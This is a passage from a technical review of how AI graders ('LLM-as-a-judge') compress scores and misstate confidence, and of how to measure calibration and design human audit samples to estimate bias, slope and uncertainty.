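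The typing experiment from the previous section is a better test because each worker's true result was known. Raters saw only one of each worker's ten pages. For each extra percentage point on that page, the human supervisors raised their estimate by 0.57 points on average and GPT-5-mini by 0.53. Both were right to raise their estimates by less than one point, because a single page is weak evidence and the best estimate lies between that page's result and the average for all workers.

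GPT-5-mini's ratings almost matched the best linear prediction of true performance. Ratings like these vary less than true performance, so the slope of j on y is below 1. But the slope of y on j is about 1, so stretching the ratings would add error. The supervisors' average slope was also reasonable, but individuals differed widely in how they rated the same result. The page score and the presence of a bonus explained only 27 percent of the variance in the supervisors' ratings, compared with 99 percent for GPT-5-mini's.

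A cluster of middling grades may mean that the grader is sensibly cautious, that it has learned the human tendency to avoid extreme scores, or that the scale doesn't make clear what its levels mean. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences passes this tendency on to models, but they didn't test the idea.

### The number and wording of levels

Coarse scales can make compression permanent. If the compressed grader in the table had to round to whole numbers, it would give a 3 to all five answers with reference scores of 2 or 3, and a 4 to the other five. No later correction could then separate the answers within each group. Rangel and Davalos ran into this problem when they used 100 human-scored essays to remap their best model's whole-number scores. Agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, fell from 0.575 to 0.538 because six possible scores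 left few places to draw new boundaries.

A longer scale helps less than one might expect from its length. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 15,406 candidate training answers in several formats. Scores from 0 to 100 carried as much detail as a scale with 7 to 12 equally used levels, which is only two to three times as much as scores from 1 to 5. When the models gave only pass or fail verdicts, several answers tied for the top score on more than three quarters of the prompts, so the choice among them was random. The researchers then trained 66 models on the selected answers and found no detectable advantage for any format.

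Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement between the students and the models with the intraclass correlation, which falls if one set of scores is shifted or spread differently from the other. It was 0.853 for scores from 0 to 5, 0.805 for 0 to 10 and 0.840 for 0 to 100. The ranking of the scales changed with the task, and 0 to 10 did best on chatbot answers. With only 25 items per task, this is weak evidence for preferring 0 to 5 in general. The students also switched scales, so some of the difference may come from changes in their scoring.

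The effect of scale design on individual scores is clearer. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that switching between continuous scores and fixed levels moved a model's scores by an average of 14.6 percent of the range on 3-point scales and 7.8 percent on 21-point scales. If scores were evenly spread, rounding alone would move them by about 12.5 percent on 3-point scales and 1.25 percent on 21-point scales. Rounding could therefore explain most of the change on 3-point scales but little of it on 21-point scales, where the models must have judged some texts differently.

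Clearer descriptions of the levels can reduce compression. When Rilke and Sliwka used verbal labels for the typing workers, GPT-5-mini put 56.5 percent of them in the middle category. When each level instead stood for a fifth of all workers, the excess in the middle disappeared. The model had the average and standard deviation of all workers' results, so it could calculate where each fifth began. It had no such information about the job applications, which another copy of the model had written to five set levels of quality. For these applications, defining the levels as fifths raised the slope of the model's ratings on the intended quality from 0.73 to 0.82. The ratings were closest to an even spread, with about 20 percent of applications at each level, when the model also rated the applications five at a time.

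## Stated confidence that is too narrow or too wide

A grader is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its judgments given a probability of 0.8 should be correct about 80 percent of the time, and its 90 percent intervals should contain the reference score 90 percent of the time. An overconfident grader is right less often than its stated confidence implies, and an underconfident one is right more often.

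A stated probability can be the chance that an answer is good or the chance that the grader's verdict is right, and confusing the two can make overconfidence look like leniency. Suppose half the answers in a set are good. A grader gives half the set a 95 percent chance of being good and the other half a 5 percent chance, and 80 percent of its verdicts are right in each half. The grader isn't lenient, because its average stated chance is 50 percent, which matches the true share of good answers. But it is overconfident, because it is 95 percent sure of its verdicts and only 80 percent of them are right.

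Intervals can miss the reference score because they are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. If errors are normally distributed and the stated standard deviation s is half the actual σ, a 95 percent interval contains the reference score only about 67 percent of the time and should be wider. If s is correct but scores average one σ too high, the interval contains the reference score about 83 percent of the time, even though its width is right.

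### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a grader states 0.99 confidence for every correct verdict and 0.95 for every wrong one. Its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, but if half its verdicts are wrong, it is badly overconfident. Another grader states 0.8 every time and is right 80 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find its mistakes. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right from wrong with the AUROC, the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for the first grader and 0.5, no better than chance, for the second.

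The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it wasn't. If a verdict's true chance of being correct is q, its expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term penalizes miscalibration and is zero when p equals q, so a grader gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. With q = 0.8, the expected score is 0.16 if the grader states 0.8 and 0.1825 if it states 0.95. The second term depends on how predictable the verdicts are, so calibration alone does not guarantee a low Brier score.

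*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures calibration alone. To compute it, one sorts verdicts into bands by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share correct in each band, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of verdicts. The result depends on the bands, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. Suppose a grader states 0.62 for 100 verdicts, of which 80 percent are correct, and 0.68 for another 100, of which 50 percent are correct. In a single band from 0.6 to 0.7, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero. If the band is split at 0.65, the ECE is 0.18. Very narrow bands can make a perfectly calibrated grader look miscalibrated, because each band holds few verdicts and the chance differences, taken as absolute values, don't cancel out.

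### Written numbers, token probabilities and repeated runs

The simplest source of stated uncertainty is a number that the grader writes beside its verdict. Because the number is generated text, the prompt's wording affects it. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten models judge whether source documents supported 2,700 pieces of text. Warning the models that they had been overconfident cut calibration error by 4.5 percentage points for older models and 3.6 for newer ones. The warning contained no information about the texts being judged, so a written number partly measures how a model responds to instructions.

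A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Just before the verdict, an evaluator can take the token probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. They measure how likely the model is to write each verdict, given what it has already written. A model that has just argued at length for A will probably write A, even if the argument is wrong. Many developers also withhold token probabilities. Hsiao reports that Claude models have never provided them, that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that GPT-5.4 provides them only in some configurations.

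An evaluator can also estimate confidence by running the grader several times and taking the share of runs that give the most common verdict. This measures consistency, so a grader that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared these three sources in fourteen models available in 2025. The models graded JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and the other subtly wrong. Repeated-run confidence came from ten runs. The table shows accuracy when the model also wrote its confidence, then the ECE for each source, all in percent. A dash means the study gives no figure.

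| Grader | Accuracy | ECE, written number | ECE, repeated runs | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77 | 12 | 13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74 | 16 | 18 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 66 | 27 | 18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60 | 31 | 15 | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56 | 33 | 42 | 43 |
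| GPT-4o | 50 | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 50 | 36 | 48 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 30 | 14 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 27 | 57 | 67 | 66 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20 | 74 | 69 | 65 |

If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average stated confidence. For written numbers, this sum is between 82 and 95 percent for thirteen of the fourteen models, while their accuracy ranges from 20 to 77 percent. Strong and weak graders therefore wrote similar confidence levels, and the stronger ones were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often.

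For nine models, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than confidence estimated from repeated runs. For GPT-4.1, the repeated-run estimate works out to about 98 percent, so it almost always repeated its verdict, whether right or wrong.

The weakest models' results need caution. Mistral Nemo scored 20 percent on choices between two answers, where random guessing would score 50 percent. The scoring was probably stricter than a simple two-way choice, perhaps counting a verdict as wrong if it changed when the answers were swapped. Since a model's confidence refers to the choice it has just made, stricter scoring would exaggerate its overconfidence.

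### Probes of internal activations

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether a grader's verdict was correct. They used the activations at the last token of the grader's output and chose the weights that minimized the Brier score on verdicts labelled correct or incorrect. The probe's output therefore estimates how often the grader was right in labelled cases with similar activations.

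For a Llama grader with 70 billion parameters, the probe's ECE was 0.025 on held-out questions from the collection used for training, compared with 0.131 for the written number and 0.202 for the majority share over ten runs. The probe also had a lower ECE than the written number on JudgeBench, which was not used to train it (0.077 against 0.145).

On RewardBench, an easier set, the probe did worse than the written confidence (0.067 against 0.045). Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's conservative estimates. A grader that always states about 90 percent confidence will seem well calibrated on any test where it is right about 90 percent of the time.

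Better calibration also didn't make the Llama grader's mistakes much easier to find. On JudgeBench, the AUROC was 0.581 for the probe and 0.580 for the written confidence score. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give for closed models, and retraining the grader may require a new probe.

### Intervals built from past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from the grader's past errors. In its simplest form, the method takes n cases with human labels, measures the absolute error of the grader's score on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90 percent coverage, it uses the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.2 points, a new score of 3.8 gets an interval from 2.6 to 5.0.

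This works because the new case's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of errors, provided the case comes from the same population as the labelled cases. The chance that its error is among the 90 smallest is therefore at least 90 percent. This guarantee holds on average across cases, so coverage may be lower for a particular kind of answer.

The simplest version widens the intervals around biased scores instead of correcting the scores. The methods that Sheng and colleagues tested avoid this by first predicting the human score from the grader's token probabilities, so the intervals can have different centres and widths. When GPT-4o mini graded the fluency of summaries, using the middle of the interval as the score cut the average squared error from 3.9 to 0.44.

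Sheng and colleagues' intervals worked less well on reasoning tasks, which had about 200 cases each. With GPT-4o mini, one method reached between 69 and 79 percent coverage, below its 90 percent target. They suggest that the small samples caused the shortfall. But the coverage guarantee holds on average for any sample size, and these figures are averages over 30 random splits, so the way the method was fitted may have broken one of the guarantee's conditions. Expanding the intervals to the nearest possible ratings raised coverage to between 79 and 83 percent.

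A method can also reach full coverage by producing intervals too wide to be useful. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that grade responses to images, three of eight conformal methods produced intervals that covered nearly 100 percent of the reference scores. These intervals were about four points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, so they excluded almost no possible scores.

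Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combined the intervals of three graders by averaging their endpoints, giving more weight to graders that had usually agreed with the others. Averaging removes the coverage guarantee, so Liu used another tenth of the labelled cases to readjust the width. The methods that reached 90 percent coverage most reliably still gave the widest intervals.

### Newer models

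Newer graders are also overconfident. In Hsiao's study, the average calibration error without the warning was 11.3 percentage points for the five older models and 11.0 for the five newer ones, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding the warning and asking the grader to argue both sides before deciding lowered GPT-5.4's error from 12.7 to 9.1 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 9.1 to 3.3.

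*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial decision model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. When judging pairs of answers, GPT-6 Astra had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 25 to 41 percent of its errors, compared with 12 to 21 percent for JEV. These shares don't measure calibration directly, because a grader that is often very confident will make more of its errors at high confidence.

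They do suggest that JEV's confidence is useful for deciding which verdicts to check. When Li, Miao and colleagues accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other 31 percent of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy was 0.9 points higher than with GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41 percent of the cost. JEV's confidence was a weaker signal when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. On prose without a reference text, all the language models they tested had close to chance accuracy but were still confident.

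In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an open decision model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 to 40 percentage points on six benchmarks. The researchers reduced the expected calibration error to between 0.03 and 0.06 with temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by a single fitted number. However, the right number may differ for a new task. The model's accuracy was also close to chance on most of the benchmarks, and on five of the six, no confidence threshold could keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below 10 percent.

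Asking other models for a second opinion may not reveal confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 confident errors by a decision model and found that the median grade from three language models was the same wrong grade in 73 of them. The models may share a weakness, or some of the human labels may be wrong.

Studies of models answering questions, rather than grading, have found similar results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98.5 percent on 123 answers, of which 83 percent were correct. On legal questions in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had an ECE of 0.29, while two decision models had 0.07 and 0.08. By contrast, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of their question types.

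Training may explain some of the overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate example answers tend towards calibrated confidence, while models trained to maximise a reward become overconfident.

### When competent people disagree

Calibration is harder to define when an answer has no single correct label. Suppose 70 percent of competent reviewers would pass an answer and 30 percent would fail it. The correct probability of a pass is 1 if the reference label is the majority verdict, but 0.7 if it is the verdict of a randomly chosen reviewer. Anyone assessing a grader has to choose one of these targets before calling it overconfident.

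Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that calibrating to majority labels can cause overconfidence on cases where annotators disagree. They simulated three groups of cases, two with clear labels and one in which annotators split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.3 to 1.1 percent. Against labels from randomly chosen annotators, however, the ECE rose from 6.3 to 9.6 percent, because the scaling pushed the split cases towards certainty. In their tests on image and language datasets, fitting to one randomly chosen annotator's label per case worked as well as fitting to the full distribution of labels. Evaluators who have several labels for each case should therefore keep them all, not just the majority verdict.

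A grader calibrated to individual reviewers might state 0.5 because it predicts that they are evenly split, or because it predicts that they are unanimous but can't predict whether they would pass or fail the answer. More labels on that answer would resolve only the second kind of uncertainty. One label per case isn't enough to tell the two situations apart, because about half of the labels will be passes either way. An evaluator needs at least two independent labels on some of the cases, since two reviewers will disagree half the time on an evenly split answer and never on a unanimous one.

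Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two kinds of doubt by treating a grader's prediction as if it were a number of expert labels, λ. If the grader predicts that a share q of experts would pass an answer, and c of the n experts asked so far have passed it, the new estimate is

(λq + c) / (λ + n)

Suppose q is 0.5 and three experts all pass the answer. If λ is 5, the estimate rises to 0.69, but if λ is 50, it rises only to 0.53. A regression on existing labels estimates λ for each case. When λ + n is small, the estimate rests on little evidence, so another label is likely to change it.

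Lail tested this by having GPT-5.6 Terra predict how the labels would divide on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Lail then chose a tenth of the pairs for extra labels. Choosing the pairs where the model's ignorance was greatest reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, so the experiment doesn't show that the more complicated method is needed.

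GPT-5.6 Terra's stated confidence was not a useful guide to its accuracy. In another of Lail's experiments, the model predicted the results of rolling 500 loaded three-sided dice from descriptions of them. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die's bias, and 15 when the description gave strong information and its predictions were almost exact. With no information, the model may have been confident that equal chances were the best guess without being confident that the die was fair.

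Some human disagreement is error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lapses of attention from real differences in how people interpret a task. It also identifies a third cause of disagreement, which is that a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable may have to choose one. People and models may choose differently even if they agree about which labels are reasonable. In a test with five commercial models grading toxicity, the usual comparison with single labels selected a grader that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels. Letting raters mark every label they find reasonable can reduce the problem.

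Texts that are hard for people to label are often hard for models too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by whether two people agreed on the label, then compared models' labels with a third person's. The models agreed with that person much less often on texts where the first two disagreed. This alone proves little, because nobody can reliably predict one person's label when people are evenly split on a text. But the models also disagreed more with each other on these texts, so disagreement between models may help evaluators decide which cases need several human labels.

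Disagreement among raters also affects what an interval should cover. If three raters give an answer 2, 3 and 4, an interval from 2.5 to 3.5 contains their average but only one of their scores. Sheng and colleagues used the average of three ratings as the reference for their summaries, so their 90 percent intervals would contain a single rater's score less than 90 percent of the time.

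## Estimating each error from an audit sample

An evaluator can separate a shift, a wrong slope and misstated uncertainty with one audit sample. The evaluator draws the cases at random or with known weights, and has humans label them before seeing any grades. A regression of the labels y on the scores j gives the shift and the slope. Dividing the errors by s, the grader's stated standard deviation, then shows whether that uncertainty is right.

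### Choosing the cases

The audited cases have to represent the cases whose scores will be corrected. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compared two models with human reviewers of scientific papers. The humans' average scores were 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear accepts, while the models, reading only the text, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. Auditing only the clear accepts would give an estimated upward bias of 0.2 to 0.4 points, while auditing only the clear rejections would give 3.6 to 3.8.

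Random sampling avoids this problem. Sampling some groups more heavily also works if the evaluator weights each group by its true share. Suppose a grader has given low marks to a tenth of 10,000 outputs, and the evaluator labels 50 of those and 50 of the rest. On average, the low marks are 0.8 points too high and the other marks are 0.2 points too low. The plain average of the 100 errors is +0.3, which makes the grader look lenient, but the weighted average is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.1, which shows it is slightly harsh.

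Sampling groups out of proportion to their size can also make the estimate less precise. To find the variance of a weighted average, multiply each group's variance by its squared weight, divide by its number of labels, and add the results. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group, the standard error (the typical sampling error of an estimate) is 0.077 with 50 labels per group and 0.060 with a proportional split of 10 and 90. The difference was larger in the audit by Choi and colleagues, where dividing the 200 labels equally among the confidence bands raised the typical error from about 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of case where the grader predicts those ratings poorly.

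The evaluator may choose cases by the grader's score but not by whether the grade proved accurate. For example, an audit of user complaints about harsh marks would make almost any grader look severe. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, warns that oversampling one end of the grader's scores biases the slope. That is true only if the relation between scores and labels is curved, because a straight line has the same slope at every score.

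A bad grader makes the estimates from a random audit less precise but doesn't invalidate the audit. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that combines model grades with randomised human audits of roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases. Its error guarantee held when the researchers raised all the graders' log-odds by 1.5, and when they reversed the graders' signal on about 8 percent of cases.

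Adjusting the grader's prompt after looking at its disagreements with the labels can spoil a random sample. Arawjo counts even informal tweaks of this kind as cheating, because they fit the grader to the audited cases and make its errors look smaller than they are elsewhere. Dropping cases without a usable score can also spoil the sample. When Afrin and Shihab asked for stated confidence in three wordings with the same meaning, between 1.8 and 10.7 percent of the requests failed. If requests fail more often on hard cases, the remaining sample is too easy, so an audit should report how many cases are missing.

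### Labelling before seeing the grade

People who see a suggested label tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers tag conversation excerpts by theme, some with a model's suggestions and some without. They scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed tags. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

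Adding more labellers doesn't solve this problem. All five labellers agreed with GPT-4 on 8 percent of its tags when they worked unaided, and on 28 to 38 percent when they saw its suggestions. High agreement between labellers can therefore mean they copied the same source. The themes were subjective and the labellers weren't experts, so specialists grading clearer tasks may copy less.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, instead varied whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's advice. They asked 150 people to judge mock criminal cases with advice from a fictitious AI system. When the advice contradicted the evidence, 66.2 percent of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen the advice. The people who judged first then saw the advice and could respond to it, and only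 43.2 percent of their responses were right. An evaluator should therefore keep the first judgement as the reference label, whatever the labeller decides later. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts in several languages, revealed the model's output only after the first judgement.

Warnings are a weaker protection. In the third experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a general warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone, but it didn't stop them from following the AI's wrong suggestions while they were using it.

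If each labeller copies the grader in part, moving a fraction c of the way from their own judgement y to the grader's score j, the recorded label is (1 − c)y + cj. This multiplies every measured error by 1 − c and changes the slope from β to (1 − c)β + c, which is closer to 1. With c = 0.5, a one-point bias looks like half a point, a slope of 2 looks like 1.5, and a grader whose errors are twice as large as stated looks perfectly calibrated.

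Labels can also depend on the grader even when nobody copies its scores. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes an audit in which a second model regraded 207 runs. The second model gave the same score 79 percent of the time and was 0.16 points more lenient on average. But the researchers point out that this comparison can't detect errors in the automatic analysis of the agents' code, because both graders worked from it.

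### The regression and the standardised errors

With the labels collected, the evaluator first *centres* the scores by subtracting their mean from each one. The regression is then

predicted y = mean of y + β × (j − mean of j)

The mean of y minus the mean of j is the shift to apply to an average score, and β is the factor by which to stretch or shrink each score's distance from the average.

Without centring, the intercept α is the prediction for a score of zero, which is not on a five-point scale, so reading α as the grader's average bias can be misleading. Morandi simulated a harsh grader by adding known errors to GPT-4's ratings and fitted the line to 1,500 cases, which gave α = 1.24 and β = 0.84. Morandi describes α as the grader's leniency offset, which would make this grader 1.24 points too harsh. At the grader's average score of 3.02, however, the line predicts 1.24 + 0.84 × 3.02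 = 3.78, so the average correction is 0.76 points.

The slope is also easy to misread. Regressing y on j gave a slope of 2 for the compressed grader in the table of ten answers, but Morandi interprets a slope well below 1 as compression towards the middle.

Next come the *standardised errors*:

z = (y − j)/s

Dividing each error by its own s gives z, which puts cases with different stated uncertainty on a common scale. If the grader has no bias and states its uncertainty correctly, z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is positive for a harsh grader and negative for a lenient one. The standard deviation of z, or *spread ratio*, is above 1 for an overconfident grader, and is 3.9 for the one in the same table.

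A wrong slope also raises the spread ratio. If the compressed grader stated an s of 0.1, its spread ratio would be about 5, even though a straight-line correction removes all its errors. Calculating the ratio twice therefore helps, once with the raw scores to test the grader's stated s, and once with the corrected scores to find the uncertainty that remains.

Many researchers instead compare the mean square of z with 1. Pernot (2024) explains in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* that this test assumes the stated uncertainty is meant to cover bias as well. The mean square equals the variance of z plus the square of its mean, so a value of 2 could come from a correct s and a bias of one standard deviation, or from no bias and an s that is 29 percent too small. Reporting the mean and standard deviation of z separately removes the ambiguity.

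Averages over the whole sample can still hide errors that cancel. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) recommends repeating the calculations within groups of cases with similar stated uncertainty. Grouping cases by score also helps, because a mean z that rises and then falls across the scale shows that the relation is curved.

### Recalibrating probabilities

For a grader that states the probability p that an answer is correct, the labels are 1 or 0 and the evaluator fits a *logistic regression*:

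logit P(correct) = a + b × logit(p)

The fitted a and b are the values that make the observed labels most probable. A calibrated grader has a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme. If the grader states confidence in its own verdict, the evaluator should first convert that confidence into the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a fail with 0.9 confidence becomes 0.1.

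Medical statisticians use the same regression to check disease predictions. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from a version with b fixed at 1. The intercept of that version, called calibration in the large, is zero when the average stated probability equals the share of correct answers, so it measures the average gap between them. When b is estimated too, a describes only the cases where the grader states 0.5.

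These two intercepts can differ a lot. Suppose a grader has a = 0 and b = 0.5, and gives half the answers a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.7. The true chances of being correct are 0.75 and 0.60, so the average stated probability is 0.80 and the share correct is about 0.68. With b fixed at 1, the intercept is about −0.7 instead of 0. The grader overstates these probabilities only because they all lie above 0.5, and it would understate probabilities below 0.5.

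The slope alone isn't enough to show calibration either. A grader that triples the true odds for every answer has a perfect slope of 1, but reports a true probability of 0.5 as 0.75. Stevens and Poppe looked at 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration (conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, 2018).

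### When one error imitates the other

If the earlier grader with a = 0 and b = 0.5 states either 0.9 or 0.1, halving the log-odds gives true probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. The grader is overconfident but has no tendency to pass or fail too many answers.

An audit at a single stated probability cannot distinguish directional bias from miscalibrated spread. Suppose someone audits only the answers that an AI evaluator gave a 0.9 probability of being correct, perhaps because those are about to be published, and finds that 75 percent are correct. If they treat the error as pure leniency, they will divide all odds by 3, since 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. This shift is exactly right for every case in the audit. But it also changes a stated 0.1 from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 27, or a probability of 0.036. If the true figure there is 0.25, the shift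 moves low probabilities in the wrong direction, and more labels at 0.9 would not reveal the error.

A shift can also make a correction fail if it changes only the slope. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested eleven models, several of which stated near-certainty while answering little better than chance. Temperature scaling can lower these probabilities only to 0.5, which is still too high for a model that is right a quarter of the time. For Gemma3-1B on one set of questions, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling, which adds a shift, cut it to 0.030.

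Bias can make a grader's intervals look overconfident. The earlier grader that correctly states s = σ but scores everything one σ too high has 95 percent intervals that cover only about 83 percent of the labels, because they extend 0.96σ below the correct centre and 2.96σ above it, instead of 1.96σ each way.

This grader's intervals cover too few labels because every score is one σ too high. Subtracting σ from every score would restore coverage to 95 percent at the original width. Widening the intervals by a factor of 1.35 would also restore coverage but leave the bias in place, and an evaluator who looks only at coverage would conclude that the intervals are too narrow. The standardised errors have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, which shows that the problem is bias and that the spread is correct. Counting the misses on each side also reveals the bias. A correct interval misses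 2.5 percent of labels on each side, whereas this grader's widened intervals miss almost 5 percent on one side and practically none on the other.

### How many labels are enough

For n labels from a random sample, the standard errors are approximately

bias: SD(j − y)/√n

slope: σ/(SD(j) × √n)

spread ratio: the ratio itself/√(2n)

The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The table assumes a five-point scale, a true slope of 1, errors with a standard deviation σ of 0.6 points, and a true spread ratio of 1.

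| Labels | Bias (points) | Slope, when scores have SD 0.8 | Slope, when scores have SD 0.2 | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Thirty labels are enough to find a bias of half a point, but distinguishing a slope of 0.8 from a slope of 1 takes at least 100, even when the scores are widely spread. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per experimental condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. Those numbers are for comparing averages and shouldn't be assumed to be enough for estimating a slope.

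The slope is hard to estimate from a narrow range of scores because a line through a tight cluster of points can tilt a long way and still fit them. Cutting the spread of the scores to a quarter quadruples the slope's standard error, and offsetting that takes sixteen times as many labels. Labelling extra cases with very high and very low scores is therefore an efficient way to estimate the slope, although the estimate of average bias must then be weighted to correct for the oversampling. Some labels should still go to the middle of the scale, because cases at the two ends alone can't show whether the relationship is curved.

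Centring the scores also makes the intercept more precise. With 100 labels, an average score of 3 and the wider spread in the table, the standard error is 0.06 points for the correction at the average score and 0.23 for the uncentred intercept. The second is larger because the uncentred intercept is the line's value at a score of zero, far outside the data.

With five labels for a rubric, the slope is almost unknown. Morandi proposes a hierarchical model that pulls each rubric's estimates towards the average of all rubrics. The experiment covered only one rubric, so it didn't test this model. More labels improved the straight-line fit only a little. The slope was 0.86 with 100 cases and 0.84 with 1,500, and the remaining error σ was 0.48 and 0.47.

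The formula for the spread ratio assumes bell-shaped errors. If a grader is usually close but occasionally far off, its errors have *heavy tails*, so a few large misses dominate the estimate and the standard error can easily double. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) warns against the usual chi-squared test of the variance for this reason and uses the bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the cases. Pernot found in simulations that even the bootstrap becomes unreliable when the tails are very heavy, including with 5,000 cases. For large samples, *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024) recommends checking the coverage of intervals, which counts a huge miss and a small one equally. Ordinary confidence intervals for the mean of z work well even in small samples.

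Pass or fail labels carry less information than scores, so logistic recalibration needs more of them. Pavlou and colleagues' formula gives a calibrated grader's slope b a standard error of about 0.40 with 30 labels, 0.22 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000, if half the answers are correct and the AUROC is 0.8. An AUROC of 0.64 nearly doubles these standard errors. When b is fixed at 1, the standard error of the shift is 1/√(n × the average of p(1 − p)), where n is the number of labels. If that average is 0.18, the standard error is 0.43 with 30 labels, 0.24 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000.

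Rare outcomes require even larger samples. When only 10 percent of cases belong to the rarer class, Pavlou and colleagues calculate that a standard error of 0.15 for the slope requires 2,020 cases at an AUROC of 0.64 and 510 at 0.8. If the systems being evaluated rarely fail, the audit may therefore need to oversample suspected failures. The formulas make assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed, so simulating the planned audit is a useful check. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found simulation more reliable than rules of thumb.

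*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found a sharp improvement at around 30 labels when correcting the combined verdicts of many graders. It appeared with one flexible correction but not with Platt or temperature scaling, so it doesn't support 30 as a general threshold. The numbers are also hard to explain. On one benchmark, the corrected probabilities had an average log loss of 0.016. A wrong verdict has a log loss of at least 0.69, so at least 97 percent of the corrected verdicts must have been right, yet the panel was 74 percent accurate before the correction.

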